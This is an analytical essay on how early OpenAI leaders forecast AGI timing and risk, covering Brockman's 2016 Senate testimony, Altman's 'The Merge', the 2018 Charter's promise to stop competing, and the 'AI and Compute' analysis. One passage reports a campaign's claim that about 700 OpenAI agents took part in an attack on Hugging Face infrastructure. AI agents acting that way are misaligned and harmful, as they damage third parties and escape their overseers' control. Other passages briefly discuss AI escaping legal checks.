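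Counted from the hearing, Brockman's range of 10 to 100 years runs from 30 November 2026 to 2116. If each year is equally likely, the middle of the range is 2071. If 10 to 20 years is as likely as 50 to 100, because each doubling is equally likely, the middle is √(10 × 100), or about 32 years, which gives 2048. The even-chance date of 2061 in the survey by Grace and colleagues falls between those two dates, and almost any AI researcher of the time could have accepted Brockman's answer.

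In 2025 Altman told the committee that OpenAI was "now confident" of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029, just over twelve years after the hearing. If all the probability lay inside Brockman's range, the chance of AGI arriving by then would have been about 2 per cent on the first reading and 8 per cent on the second. Nine years of surprising progress could reasonably change a forecast that much, but Altman also used a less demanding definition in 2025. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that handles increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. That covers less than "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's charter.

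Cruz asked whether Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, was right that AI might be "summoning the demon". The witnesses agreed that AI currently posed no imminent threat but that it was time to start thinking about the dangers, according to CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016), an account by an association of computing researchers. Brockman compared the field's progress to the development of the integrated circuit and said AI was still at "vacuum-tube level". The comparison implies that at least one basic invention was missing, but it is little guide to timing, because engineers built the first integrated circuits in the late 1950s, about fifty years after the first amplifying vacuum tube but less than fifteen after ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer.

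### What Brockman asked of government

Brockman first asked the government to maintain or increase its support for basic research, without naming a sum for AI. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related technology in 2015, and he cited evidence that the best level of funding for basic research in general was two to four times actual spending. He also wanted more competitive salaries for academics on federal grants, because industry was hiring so many of them. Finally, he wanted grants that would bring lawyers, farmers' advisers and philosophers into the field.

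His second request, for public contests and measurements, is more relevant to timing. In 2004 the defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless cars over 150 miles of desert, and the best car covered seven. Three years later, six of eleven teams completed a DARPA course that simulated city driving. Brockman cited this as evidence that a clear goal speeds up research. It also shows that success in a contest can be a poor guide to when a product will be ready, since companies were still working on selling the technology nine years after the second race. Brockman wanted the government to track the whole field and forecast its progress, because researchers tend to look only at their own part of it.

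Finally, he asked for coordination on safety, security and ethics. He wrote that the builders of the internet had treated security as an afterthought and that people were still suffering the consequences. He wanted a federal subcommittee to meet AI companies regularly and tell them which aspects of progress the subcommittee needed to follow, so that they could supply the right measurements.

These proposals overlap with the first of Altman's five from 2015, which was for regulators to monitor progress worldwide. They don't include a new agency, isolated computers or human approval of self-improving software. In his written statement, Brockman told senators that AI needed early attention to safety, but he didn't mention superhuman machines, extinction or the fact that both of OpenAI's chairmen had called AI a danger to human survival. Legislators with power over research budgets were perhaps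 the wrong audience for an alarming forecast with a ninety-year range, though they could also have passed the regulation Altman had wanted.

Brockman told the hearing that the biggest risk was that "we lose the openness we have", The Register reported. This is in tension with Sutskever's private plan to become less open as AI got closer, but consistent with what Brockman had written on Reddit, if he meant the openness of 2016. While Musk was still among its listed sponsors, OpenAI also wrote on its website that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

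### Larger models

By late 2017 Brockman was talking more about computing power. In Y Combinator's podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), which Altman joined, Brockman predicted that hardware for neural networks would get faster than people expected, and that larger models would then behave in "qualitatively different" ways. His example was a model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. To do this well it had to learn spelling, then punctuation, then something about meaning, and it ended up among the best systems at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. A slightly smaller model lacked this ability, and Brockman said nobody knew what a slightly larger one would do because "we can't run those models yet".

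One ability in one model is thin evidence for a general rule, and it doesn't show how much larger a model must be to gain the next ability. But it weakens Karpathy's answer about the genie. The model used existing text and a very simple objective, so for this task, at least, a bigger computer was much of what the researchers had lacked. Brockman's prediction has held up well, since the language models behind ChatGPT also learned to predict text and gained many abilities as they grew.

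The podcast was mainly about a program that played one-on-one matches of the video game *Dota 2*. After a week or two of engineering, a bot that learned by playing against itself beat one that a colleague had spent three months writing by hand. The team posted its best bot's rating on the wall, and the rating rose in an almost straight line. Brockman said this really meant an exponential increase in strength.

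Both descriptions can be true. Suppose each week's bot wins three games for every one it loses to the previous week's bot. In a chess-style rating system, the rating rises by the same amount every week, while the odds of beating the original bot triple. After ten weeks the odds are 3^10, or about 59,000 to one. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale, which is a problem for anyone who predicts an early date from "exponential progress" without saying what is growing.

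### Whose guess was 2025 to 2075?

Altman made that argument again a few weeks later in *The Merge*, a Medium post about the idea that people and machines will join together in some way. He also copied it to his own blog. The post had appeared by 7 December 2017, when the blogger Alex Hudson replied to it.

Altman began by describing a popular topic in Silicon Valley, what year humans and machines would merge or, failing that, what year something would surpass humans. "Most guesses seem to be between 2025 and 2075," he wrote. He was describing other people's guesses, but ForkLog, a news site, later reported that Altman himself had suggested the merging could occur by 2025.

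The range also covers at least three events: people merging with machines, rapidly improving AI surpassing people, and a genetically enhanced species surpassing them. It would include both a guess of 2030 for a brain implant and a guess of 2070 for superhuman AI. The words "most" and "seem" make the claim looser still, since up to half the guesses could lie outside the range.

Altman himself thought it would "probably" happen "sooner than most people think", but he didn't say who "most people" were. If he meant the people in Silicon Valley who were making guesses, and their typical guess was the middle of the range, he expected it before 2050. If he meant the general public, many of whom had presumably never thought about the question or expected it never to happen, even 2090 would fit his claim. It is also unclear what "it" refers to, because his previous sentence describes two outcomes,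 a successful merge and a future in which digital intelligence replaces people.

### A best case that had already begun

Altman called a merge of humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, because only one can be. A merge, he said, would put everyone on one team whose members care about each other. In 2015, however, he had mainly feared an indifferent machine, not a rival. A rival might accept a partnership, but an indifferent machine has no reason to unless people can offer it something.

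Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, similarly noted that Altman's idea depends on the machines wanting to bring us with them. Even if a machine were willing, the partnership might not stay equal. Suppose a person and a machine contribute equally to a merged mind, and the machine's ability doubles every two years while the brain stays as it is. After twenty years the person contributes 1 part in 1,025, or about 0.1 per cent, and it is hard to see what would stop the machine's goals from determining everything. Altman could reply that genetic enhancement, which he also expected, would improve the brain, but it would have to do so very fast.

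He also believed the merge was already "a few years in". He wrote that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. But these examples show machines influencing people, as a slot machine influences a gambler, which falls short of merging with them. Although Altman considered the merge the best case, he disliked these early signs of it. In a footnote he complained that he was angry and unhappy more often than before and could "still wistfully remember" having an attention span.

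Altman's claims about "the merge" are easier to reconcile if the term has two meanings. One is a growing dependence between people and machines, which had begun by 2017 on any reasonable view. This fits his claim that the merge had started. The other is a good outcome of that dependence, which he called the best case but thought people still had to "figure out". The growing dependence is no evidence that people are on the way to the good outcome. The question Altman opened with also no longer applies under the first meaning, because a gradual process that is already under way has no single year for anyone to guess. Hudson was fairly sure that the merge had not started, and thought it more interesting to ask what would show that it had. Altman's definition makes that hard to answer, because he allowed the merge to take forms as different as electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with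 a chatbot.

### Computing power and breakthroughs

Altman said he expected superhuman AI soon because hardware was improving exponentially and the number of smart people working on AI was growing exponentially too. He called the result a double exponential, as he had in 2015, but the trends he named don't produce one in either case. He also said AI was helping to design better chips, which is closer to a double exponential because it could raise the growth rate itself.

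His new point was something he had learned at OpenAI, where he was most surprised by "just how correlated increasing computing power and AI breakthroughs are". He gave no figures, and OpenAI didn't publish its measurements of computing power until five months later. The correlation doesn't show that more computing power alone would have produced the breakthroughs, because any two things that rise over the same years will be correlated, and a laboratory will naturally use its largest computers on its most promising ideas. OpenAI did act on the belief that computing power mattered, however. When it set up a company that could take investors' money, OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power as well as new algorithms, and that it would need billions of dollars.

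Altman was more exact in his 2025 testimony, telling senators that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. By that rule, intelligence rises only linearly as hardware improves exponentially. He added that the social and economic value of each step grows faster than exponentially, so in his later account the value of AI "gets away from you", rather than its intelligence. Rapid growth in value is a much weaker reason to fear a sudden jump past human ability, at least until AI also speeds up the research.

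### What changed after 2015

| Subject | Altman's posts of early 2015 | *The Merge* |
|---|---|---|
| Will superhuman AI exist? | Very likely, at some point | It "is going to happen", unless people destroy themselves first |
| When? | "Probably still decades away" | Probably sooner than most people think |
| What could happen to people? | Extinction | They could "fade into an evolutionary tree branch" |
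| What should governments do? | Five proposals, with inspections and safety checks | Coordinate worldwide |
| What is a merge? | The most optimistic version of a plan that could wait | Probably the best case, and already under way |

Altman became more certain that superhuman AI would come. He also wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped", which he had told Musk privately in May 2015 but had not stressed in his posts. He argued that scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. Because this claim has no deadline, the fact that an advance hasn't happened yet can't refute it, and the claim can't support an early date.

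He became vaguer about timing, moving from "decades away", which at least rules out the next few years, to "sooner than most people think", which fits almost any date. The change in tone suggests that he now expected superhuman AI earlier, and the lesson about computing power would explain why. But this isn't conclusive, because someone who expected superhuman AI in 2045, while most people expected it in 2070, could have written both phrases.

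His advice became vaguer too. He wanted the whole world to take the matter more seriously and said coordination would be slow, but he no longer mentioned an agency, inspections or checks on self-improving software. He didn't say whether he had given up on rules, which might still slow the process or make it safer even if they can't stop it.

Altman has since backed the idea by co-founding Merge Labs, a company working on links between brains and computers, though according to ForkLog he hasn't invested his own money. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reported in January 2026 that the company had raised $252 million from OpenAI and others. On 1 May 2026 Altman tweeted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this with his 2017 post and argued that he doesn't expect humanity to exist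 in its current form for long. The post supports the claim about humanity's form, but "for long" is the magazine's addition, since Altman had named no year of his own.

### "The OpenAI Mission"

Brockman returned to the subject with Sutskever in an undated blog post, *The OpenAI Mission*. They wrote that OpenAI had announced its new investment company "today", and OpenAI's announcement is dated 11 March 2019, so the post came more than two years after the Senate hearing.

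They recalled that AI research had stalled several times in sixty years, and that people had come to see it as a field that wouldn't deliver. They wrote that steady progress since 2012 was reason enough to begin "taking AGI seriously", though they found it hard to judge how distant it was. The launch announcement had been just as uncertain about timing. One of the two, evidently Sutskever since he mentions sixteen years of work on deep learning, added that he had come to think AGI "might become a reality on a timescale relevant to my lifetime". He was 32, so this timescale could easily extend to 2060 or later.

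Brockman and Sutskever were more specific about danger than Brockman had been in Washington. They compared AGI to a "hyper-effective company", which can do great good but can also behave like a logging firm that destroys a rainforest. They feared that an operator might give AGI the wrong goals, that criminals might subvert it, or that an economy might grow out of control without making people's lives better. The comparison makes the danger easy to picture, but also makes it look more manageable than in Altman's 2015 posts. A company needs employees, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and a government can take it to court. An AGI that did the employees' work would remove the check they provide, and a sufficiently capable one might escape the courts. Brockman and Sutskever partly allowed for this when they wrote that powerful systems are hard to change once in use, and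 that people should deal with the risks before anyone builds AGI.

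## The OpenAI Charter, April 2018

OpenAI published its principles in a short document, the OpenAI Charter, eleven months before Brockman and Sutskever wrote that post. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's policy director, included the Charter in his testimony to the House of Representatives on 18 April and said it governed how OpenAI approached its mission. OpenAI had worked out the strategy in the Charter over two years, with comments from people inside and outside the organisation.

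The Charter opens with the mission, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity" once the definition in the middle of the sentence is left out. OpenAI would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. Four groups of commitments follow:

- **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI would use any influence it had over AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid helping anyone to concentrate power unduly. Its main duty was to humanity, though it expected to need a lot of money.
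- **Long-term safety.** It would do the research needed to make AGI safe, and would stop competing with a careful rival that was about to get there first.
- **Technical leadership.** It had to be at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".
- **Cooperative orientation.** It would work with other institutions and share research that helped society to prepare.

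The commitments to safety and to leadership are in tension. A lab that wants to stay at the cutting edge has to match every rival's pace, which adds to the race OpenAI feared. But a lab far behind the leader can offer little help, and its promise to stop competing does little good.

On timing, OpenAI wrote only that "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain".

### What would count as AGI

OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition concerns what machines can do, so one can apply it without settling whether they think or feel. It sets a slightly higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's poll, where matching a typical human in most professions was enough, and a much lower one than the survey by Grace and colleagues, which covered every task.

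"Highly autonomous" presumably means that the systems work with little direction, but OpenAI didn't say how little. "Outperform humans" could mean beating the average worker or the best one, and doing better work or just cheaper work. A translation program that makes slightly more mistakes than a professional, at a thousandth of the price, outperforms her only on cost. "Most" means more than half, but OpenAI didn't say whether to count jobs, tasks, hours or pay. "Economically valuable work" probably includes paid childcare but not the unpaid care parents give their own children.

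These gaps matter for a system that excels at desk work but has no body. For example, an economy might have 40 desk workers, who earn $90,000 a year each, and 60 physical workers, who earn $40,000 each. The system outperforms every desk worker but can do none of the physical jobs.

| How to count the work | Desk work's share | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 40% | No |
| Pay before the system arrives | 60% | Yes |
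| Value after the system cuts the price of desk work by 90% | 13% | No |

The last row assumes that people buy the same amount of desk work as before. Oddly, this means that the better the system does, the less its work is worth and the further it falls short of AGI. A sensible judge would use the earlier prices, but would still have to choose between counting workers and counting pay.

A system this good at engineering might soon design robots to do physical work, but factories take time to build, and until the robots worked the system couldn't do jobs like plumbing. Lacking a body affects whether a system meets the definition of AGI more than it affects how dangerous the system is. A program that outperformed every desk worker would also outperform AI researchers and hackers, so recursive self-improvement could begin before the program could do most people's jobs. OpenAI expected AI to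 have a broad effect on society before AGI, but its promise to stop competing applied only to AGI.

A system that needs constant supervision seems easier to classify. Suppose a program writes better contracts than any lawyer, except that one in fifty contains a ruinous clause, so a lawyer has to read every line. The program isn't highly autonomous, so it isn't AGI, however good its other contracts are. It may also barely outperform people. If a lawyer needs five hours to write a contract and four to check the program's, the program saves one hour.

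But it matters why the program is supervised. If it could safely work alone, and a person approved each contract only because the law required it, it would be strange not to call the program autonomous. Otherwise, a lab could indefinitely keep its systems from counting as AGI by hiring someone to approve their work.

A machine may also need supervision because it acts too freely. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says that around 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. The agents could act without supervision, but they clearly needed more of it than they had.

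OpenAI has also used other definitions of AGI. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention autonomy or work. The desk-bound system would probably meet this definition, and the contract program might if it were as clever in other fields.

Under a clause in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traced the clause's changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under the companies' 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in total profits. This test is a poor substitute for the Charter's definition, because a closely supervised program could pass it by selling well, while a fully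 autonomous one could fail it if cheap competitors kept its profits down. In October 2025 the companies agreed that independent experts would check any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 they signed new terms that appear to have ended the clause.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

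The promise could help in Bostrom's example, where the leading lab needs six more months to make its AI safe but is only one month ahead. If OpenAI is in second place and the next lab is eight months behind the leader, the leader has time to finish once OpenAI drops out. If a careless lab is only two months behind, OpenAI's withdrawal gains the leader just one month. The promise would then be enough only if OpenAI's researchers helped the leader finish six months of safety work in two.

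The promise also leaves OpenAI plenty of room to avoid keeping it. OpenAI didn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and any lab can persuade itself that its rivals are less careful than it is. The rival would have to agree to the help too, since OpenAI planned to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements". But nobody in 2018 could have written precise terms for labs and methods that didn't yet exist, and employees and critics can try to hold OpenAI to even a loose public promise.

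### Two years from when?

OpenAI said a typical trigger for this promise might be that the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The clause does not predict AGI by 2020, because the two years start whenever the judgment is made, not in April 2018. Someone who expected AGI in 2100 could have signed the Charter and supposed that the promise would first matter in about 2098. The only hint about timing is that people who were certain AGI was centuries away would hardly have bothered to write the clause.

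Applying the trigger would take a forecast, and the result could depend on small choices. Suppose OpenAI's directors ask five experts for the chance that a careful rival will build AGI within two years, and the answers are 80, 65, 55, 30 and 20 per cent. The median is 55 per cent, so OpenAI should stop competing, but the average is 50 per cent, which isn't better than even, so OpenAI can carry on. The expert who said 30 might have assumed that AGI must be able to do physical work, and would say 70 for a system that only did desk work. That answer would raise the average to 58 per cent, above the threshold.

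The example also applies to a single project. If three careful rivals each have an independent 40 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, none meets the condition, although the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. OpenAI could therefore keep racing in the kind of close contest that worried it, even when AGI was very likely to arrive within two years.

OpenAI did not say in the Charter who would make the decision. It would presumably have fallen to the nonprofit's board. After OpenAI set up a company for investors, that company's operating agreement supported a strict reading of the Charter. Not For Private Gain quotes the agreement's rule that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

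Since the restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit public benefit corporation. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The Foundation's stake in the corporation is worth close to $200 billion, so its directors would be deciding whether to give up a large part of their own organisation's wealth.

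Not For Private Gain explains that on safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions that covers. If the directors treated helping a rival as a business decision, they could weigh the cost to investors, but they couldn't if it were a safety decision.

### Publishing less

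OpenAI said in the Charter that it published most of its AI research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

In December 2015, OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish, and Altman argued that many AIs, controlled by many people, would protect the public from a few bad ones. In the Charter, OpenAI still feared concentrated power but no longer proposed that remedy. It would instead guard against the danger by using its own influence well. OpenAI had earlier kept the option of withholding some work, but in the Charter it said it expected to publish less.

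OpenAI gave no date for the change and no list of what it would withhold, which makes the prediction hard to check. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is holding back a method because it is dangerous or because it is profitable.

An early case was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 without at first releasing the full version. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the nervousness about releasing its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) was, in retrospect, "a misplaced worry". He added that it had led to OpenAI's strategy of releasing systems in stages so that society could adapt. Although the feared harm never came, the precaution may still have been reasonable, because OpenAI had no experience of releasing such a model.

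### What became of the promise

The first known dispute about the promise came a year after the Charter. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had argued for what he called a "merge and assist" clause and made it his top safety demand when Microsoft was about to invest in 2019, according to Tech Brew's account of his notes. A New Yorker investigation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, reports that Altman accepted the demand, but as the deal was closing Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. By this account, Altman denied the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm it. Altman told the magazine he doesn't remember this.

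Amodei now runs a competitor, so he isn't a neutral witness. The "eighty per cent" figure is also hard to defend, because OpenAI had promised in the Charter only to assist a rival, which didn't require a merger. It could still have stopped its own project and lent the rival its researchers. But a merger would be the most complete form of assistance, and Microsoft could now forbid it.

OpenAI later cited the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the arrangements meant to give the company good incentives. The restructuring then gave the Charter some official backing. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new corporation to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, and Delaware set a similar condition, according to Delaware News (2025).

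Altman left the promise out of the five principles he published in April 2026. Desmarais (2026) reported the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, under a heading that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". The heading goes too far, because Altman neither withdrew the promise nor mentioned the Charter. The closest he came to it was saying that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which a company can do while remaining a competitor. He also pledged to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but didn't explain why he had left out the promise. By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing the five principles as the guide to its work.

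In September 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact. Not For Private Gain found little public sign of how OpenAI now regarded the promise, and asked the company to confirm it and describe any steps taken to prepare to carry it out. It also noted that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right and no rival was ahead, the promise wouldn't apply, since it covers only a project that gets close to AGI "before we do".

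In November 2026, Altman called for a different answer to the race, limits on superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman wrote that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power, but they wanted all the leading labs to share the limits so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Under this plan no lab has to give up its project, and OpenAI wouldn't have to decide which rival deserved its help. But the plan needs every serious competitor to take part, whereas OpenAI could keep its 2018 promise with the consent of just one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

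## The analysis of training compute, May 2018

Altman and Musk had both argued from exponential progress without publishing any measurements of it. In May 2018, a month after the Charter, OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published some in *AI and compute*. The paper reports that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months.

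A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that better algorithms, more data and more compute drive AI forward. Of these, only compute was easy to count. They preferred the total for a single model to the speed of one chip or the size of the biggest data centre because they thought it most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Their chart plots operations against dates but doesn't measure what the systems could do, so it can't show how close a machine is to human ability.

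### What they counted

"AI and Compute" measures training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, which is 10^15 × 86,400, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, rounded to 10^20. The analysis counts additions and multiplications as separate operations. It estimates the number of operations a system actually performed, which is well below the theoretical maximum for its chips. It leaves out ensembles, which combine the answers of several trained models.

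The chart shows 15 systems. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were published in enough detail to estimate that compute. The systems include the Baidu speech recogniser that Amodei had worked on, DeepMind's Atari program and OpenAI's *Dota 2* bot. The series starts with AlexNet, the network whose win in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the deep learning boom. It ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind programs from 2017 that learned board games by playing against themselves.

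Leaving out famous results that needed little compute suits a study of how fast the biggest runs were growing. But it means the chart can't be used to test Altman's remark of December 2017 that computing power and breakthroughs were closely correlated. OpenAI listed six such results in an appendix. One of them, from June 2017, was the transformer, the network design behind the later GPT language models. It took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, took 1,860, according to Carey (2018) in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, or about 21,000 times as much.

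Amodei and Hernandez also applied their rule loosely. Their chart includes the Atari program at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 1/200 of the compute that AlexNet had used earlier.

### AlexNet, counted twice

They made their estimates in two ways. When a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples the network worked through. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one picture, and it went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times. Each step is two operations. Learning from a picture also takes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the connections and costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the total triples:

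1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations ≈ 0.0056 petaflop/s-days

They published 0.0054, presumably because they rounded the inputs only for print.

When a paper lacked those details, they started from the hardware. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a theoretical top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Amodei and Hernandez assumed from experience that a GPU manages about 33 per cent of its top speed in practice:

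2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

They rounded the number of operations up slightly and so published 0.0058. They gave both estimates for five systems, in petaflop/s-days:

| System | Counting operations | From GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
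| Neural Architecture Search (designing networks) | 22 | 31 |

The widest gap is about 40 per cent, well within their stated aim of being right within a factor of 2 or 3. They also checked most cases with the researchers who had built the system. The inputs printed for Seq2Seq multiply to 0.13, not 0.085, so their arithmetic has at least one error, but it is also within that margin.

Two of the larger entries are more questionable. Google's translation system is listed at 79 petaflop/s-days, though the run described in the paper used only about 2.5. Google had trained its production version on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, going through it once instead of ten times, so Amodei and Hernandez multiplied by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. Neural Architecture Search trained 12,800 networks to find a good one, so its figure only loosely fits the description of compute "used to train a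 single model".

### From 300,000-fold to 3.4 months

The number of doublings in a 300,000-fold increase is

log₂(300,000) ≈ 18.2

and at 3.4 months each they take 18.2 × 3.4, or about 62 months. AlexNet won its contest in September 2012 and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, 61 months later, so the two halves of the headline agree. (The 3.4 months comes from the line of best fit through all the points, not just the first and last.)

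OpenAI compared this growth with Moore's law, the long-standing trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. At that rate, the number doubles 2.6 times in 62 months and grows about sixfold. OpenAI gives sevenfold, which fits 67 months, roughly the time from AlexNet to the post.

Errors in the estimates have only a modest effect on the doubling time. If AlexNet used three times as much compute as estimated, and AlphaGo Zero a third as much, the increase shrinks to about 33,000-fold, which is 15 doublings, or one every 4.1 months. Errors in the opposite direction would give 2.9 months. The result also does not depend entirely on DeepMind's Go programs. From AlexNet to Google's translation system in September 2016, compute increased about 13,600-fold in 48 months, doubling every 3.5 months. Multiplying the translation run by 10 instead of 32 gives a doubling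 time of 4.0 months.

The post first appeared with slightly different numbers, which AI Impacts quoted at the time:

| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the largest runs | 3.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Doubling time under Moore's law | 18 months | 2 years |
| Growth under Moore's law since 2012 | 12-fold | 7-fold |

The best-fit line in the original analysis already had a doubling time of 3.43 months, so the change to 3.4 only corrected the rounding. The 300,000-fold increase didn't change. Extrapolating for ten years from the corrected doubling time gives about twice as much compute as the original one, a small difference next to the total increase. The correction to the Moore's law figure, from a 12-fold increase to a 7-fold one, is larger. It raises the ratio between the growth in training compute and Moore's law from 25,000 to about 43,000.

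### Four eras, and the half-century before

Amodei and Hernandez divided the chart into four eras. Before 2012 few researchers used GPUs for machine learning, so results on this scale were hard to achieve. From 2012 to 2014 most projects used one to eight GPUs and 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days of compute. From 2014 to 2016 the large projects used 10 to 100 faster GPUs and reached 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days, beyond which adding GPUs brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017 researchers got past that limit by processing far more examples at once, searching over thousands of network designs in parallel, or having a program generate its own training games, as AlphaGo Zero did. Google also built chips specially for neural networks.

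They wrote that most of the growth came from researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. By their figures, Xception, a Google image network from 2016, used nearly 900 times the compute of AlexNet. It ran on 30 times as many GPUs for 5.5 times as long, and each GPU was rated 5.4 times as fast. Faster chips therefore accounted for a factor of 5.4, and using more chips for longer accounted for the remaining factor of about 165. A laboratory can raise its spending much faster than engineers can improve a chip, but its funds limit how long it can keep doing so.

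In November 2019 OpenAI published an addendum covering a longer period. Brockman and Sutskever were among the four people who wrote it, according to Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. The addendum goes back to the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network, and finds that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. At that rate, compute grew by a factor of about 95 million in 53 years. If it doubled every 3.4 months, the same growth would take seven and a half years.

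OpenAI intended the estimates for these older systems to be right only to an order of magnitude, which is enough for a trend this long. It also noted that the booms and busts in AI funding hardly show in the data. But the addendum covers only systems that learn. Much of the money in the earlier booms went to expert systems, which follow rules that people write by hand, so a collapse in spending on those would not appear on the chart.

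### What they said would happen next

Amodei and Hernandez gave several reasons why the trend might continue. Start-ups were designing AI chips, and some promised large efficiency gains within one or two years. The gains from the new ways of using many chips at once could in principle multiply each other. Companies already used most of their neural network compute to run finished models, so they had, or could afford, many more chips than anyone had yet used for training. The largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

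However, "AI and Compute" said that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit the efficiency of each one. It described these limits as still far away and said that, with enough economic incentive, the trend could continue "for several more years".

"Far away" is misleading about the time involved, though it is true of the amount of money. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion is a 200,000-fold increase, but at tenfold a year it would take just over five years, or six to seven if chips get cheaper in the meantime.

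"AI and Compute" concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". Someone could agree with that whether they gave the trend a 30 or a 90 per cent chance of continuing. The forecast is about compute, over an undefined period, and the analysis gives no date for AGI or any other level of ability. It said that past trends could not show how long the growth would last or what would happen while it did. But it argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start work on safety and misuse at once. In the addendum, OpenAI called itself "very uncertain about the future of compute usage" and asked governments to fund academic researchers, who could no longer afford some kinds of work. Brockman and Sutskever soon used the trend to argue that AGI might be near, but that argument isn't in the analysis.

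### How soon the money would run out

Ryan Carey replied on the AI Impacts website in July 2018. He accepted the trend and asked how long anyone could afford to continue it. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million in computing, including the experiments before the final run. Hardware prices were falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, while the compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold in less than a year. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

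That range is slightly too long. Carey had worked out that compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years, and then put 0.97 into a formula that needed the number of tenfold increases in a year, which is 1.03. With the right number, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and the money runs out a few months earlier:

| Who pays | Most they could spend on one experiment | Carey's estimate | Corrected |
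|---|---|---|---|
| A technology company | $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| The US government | $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |

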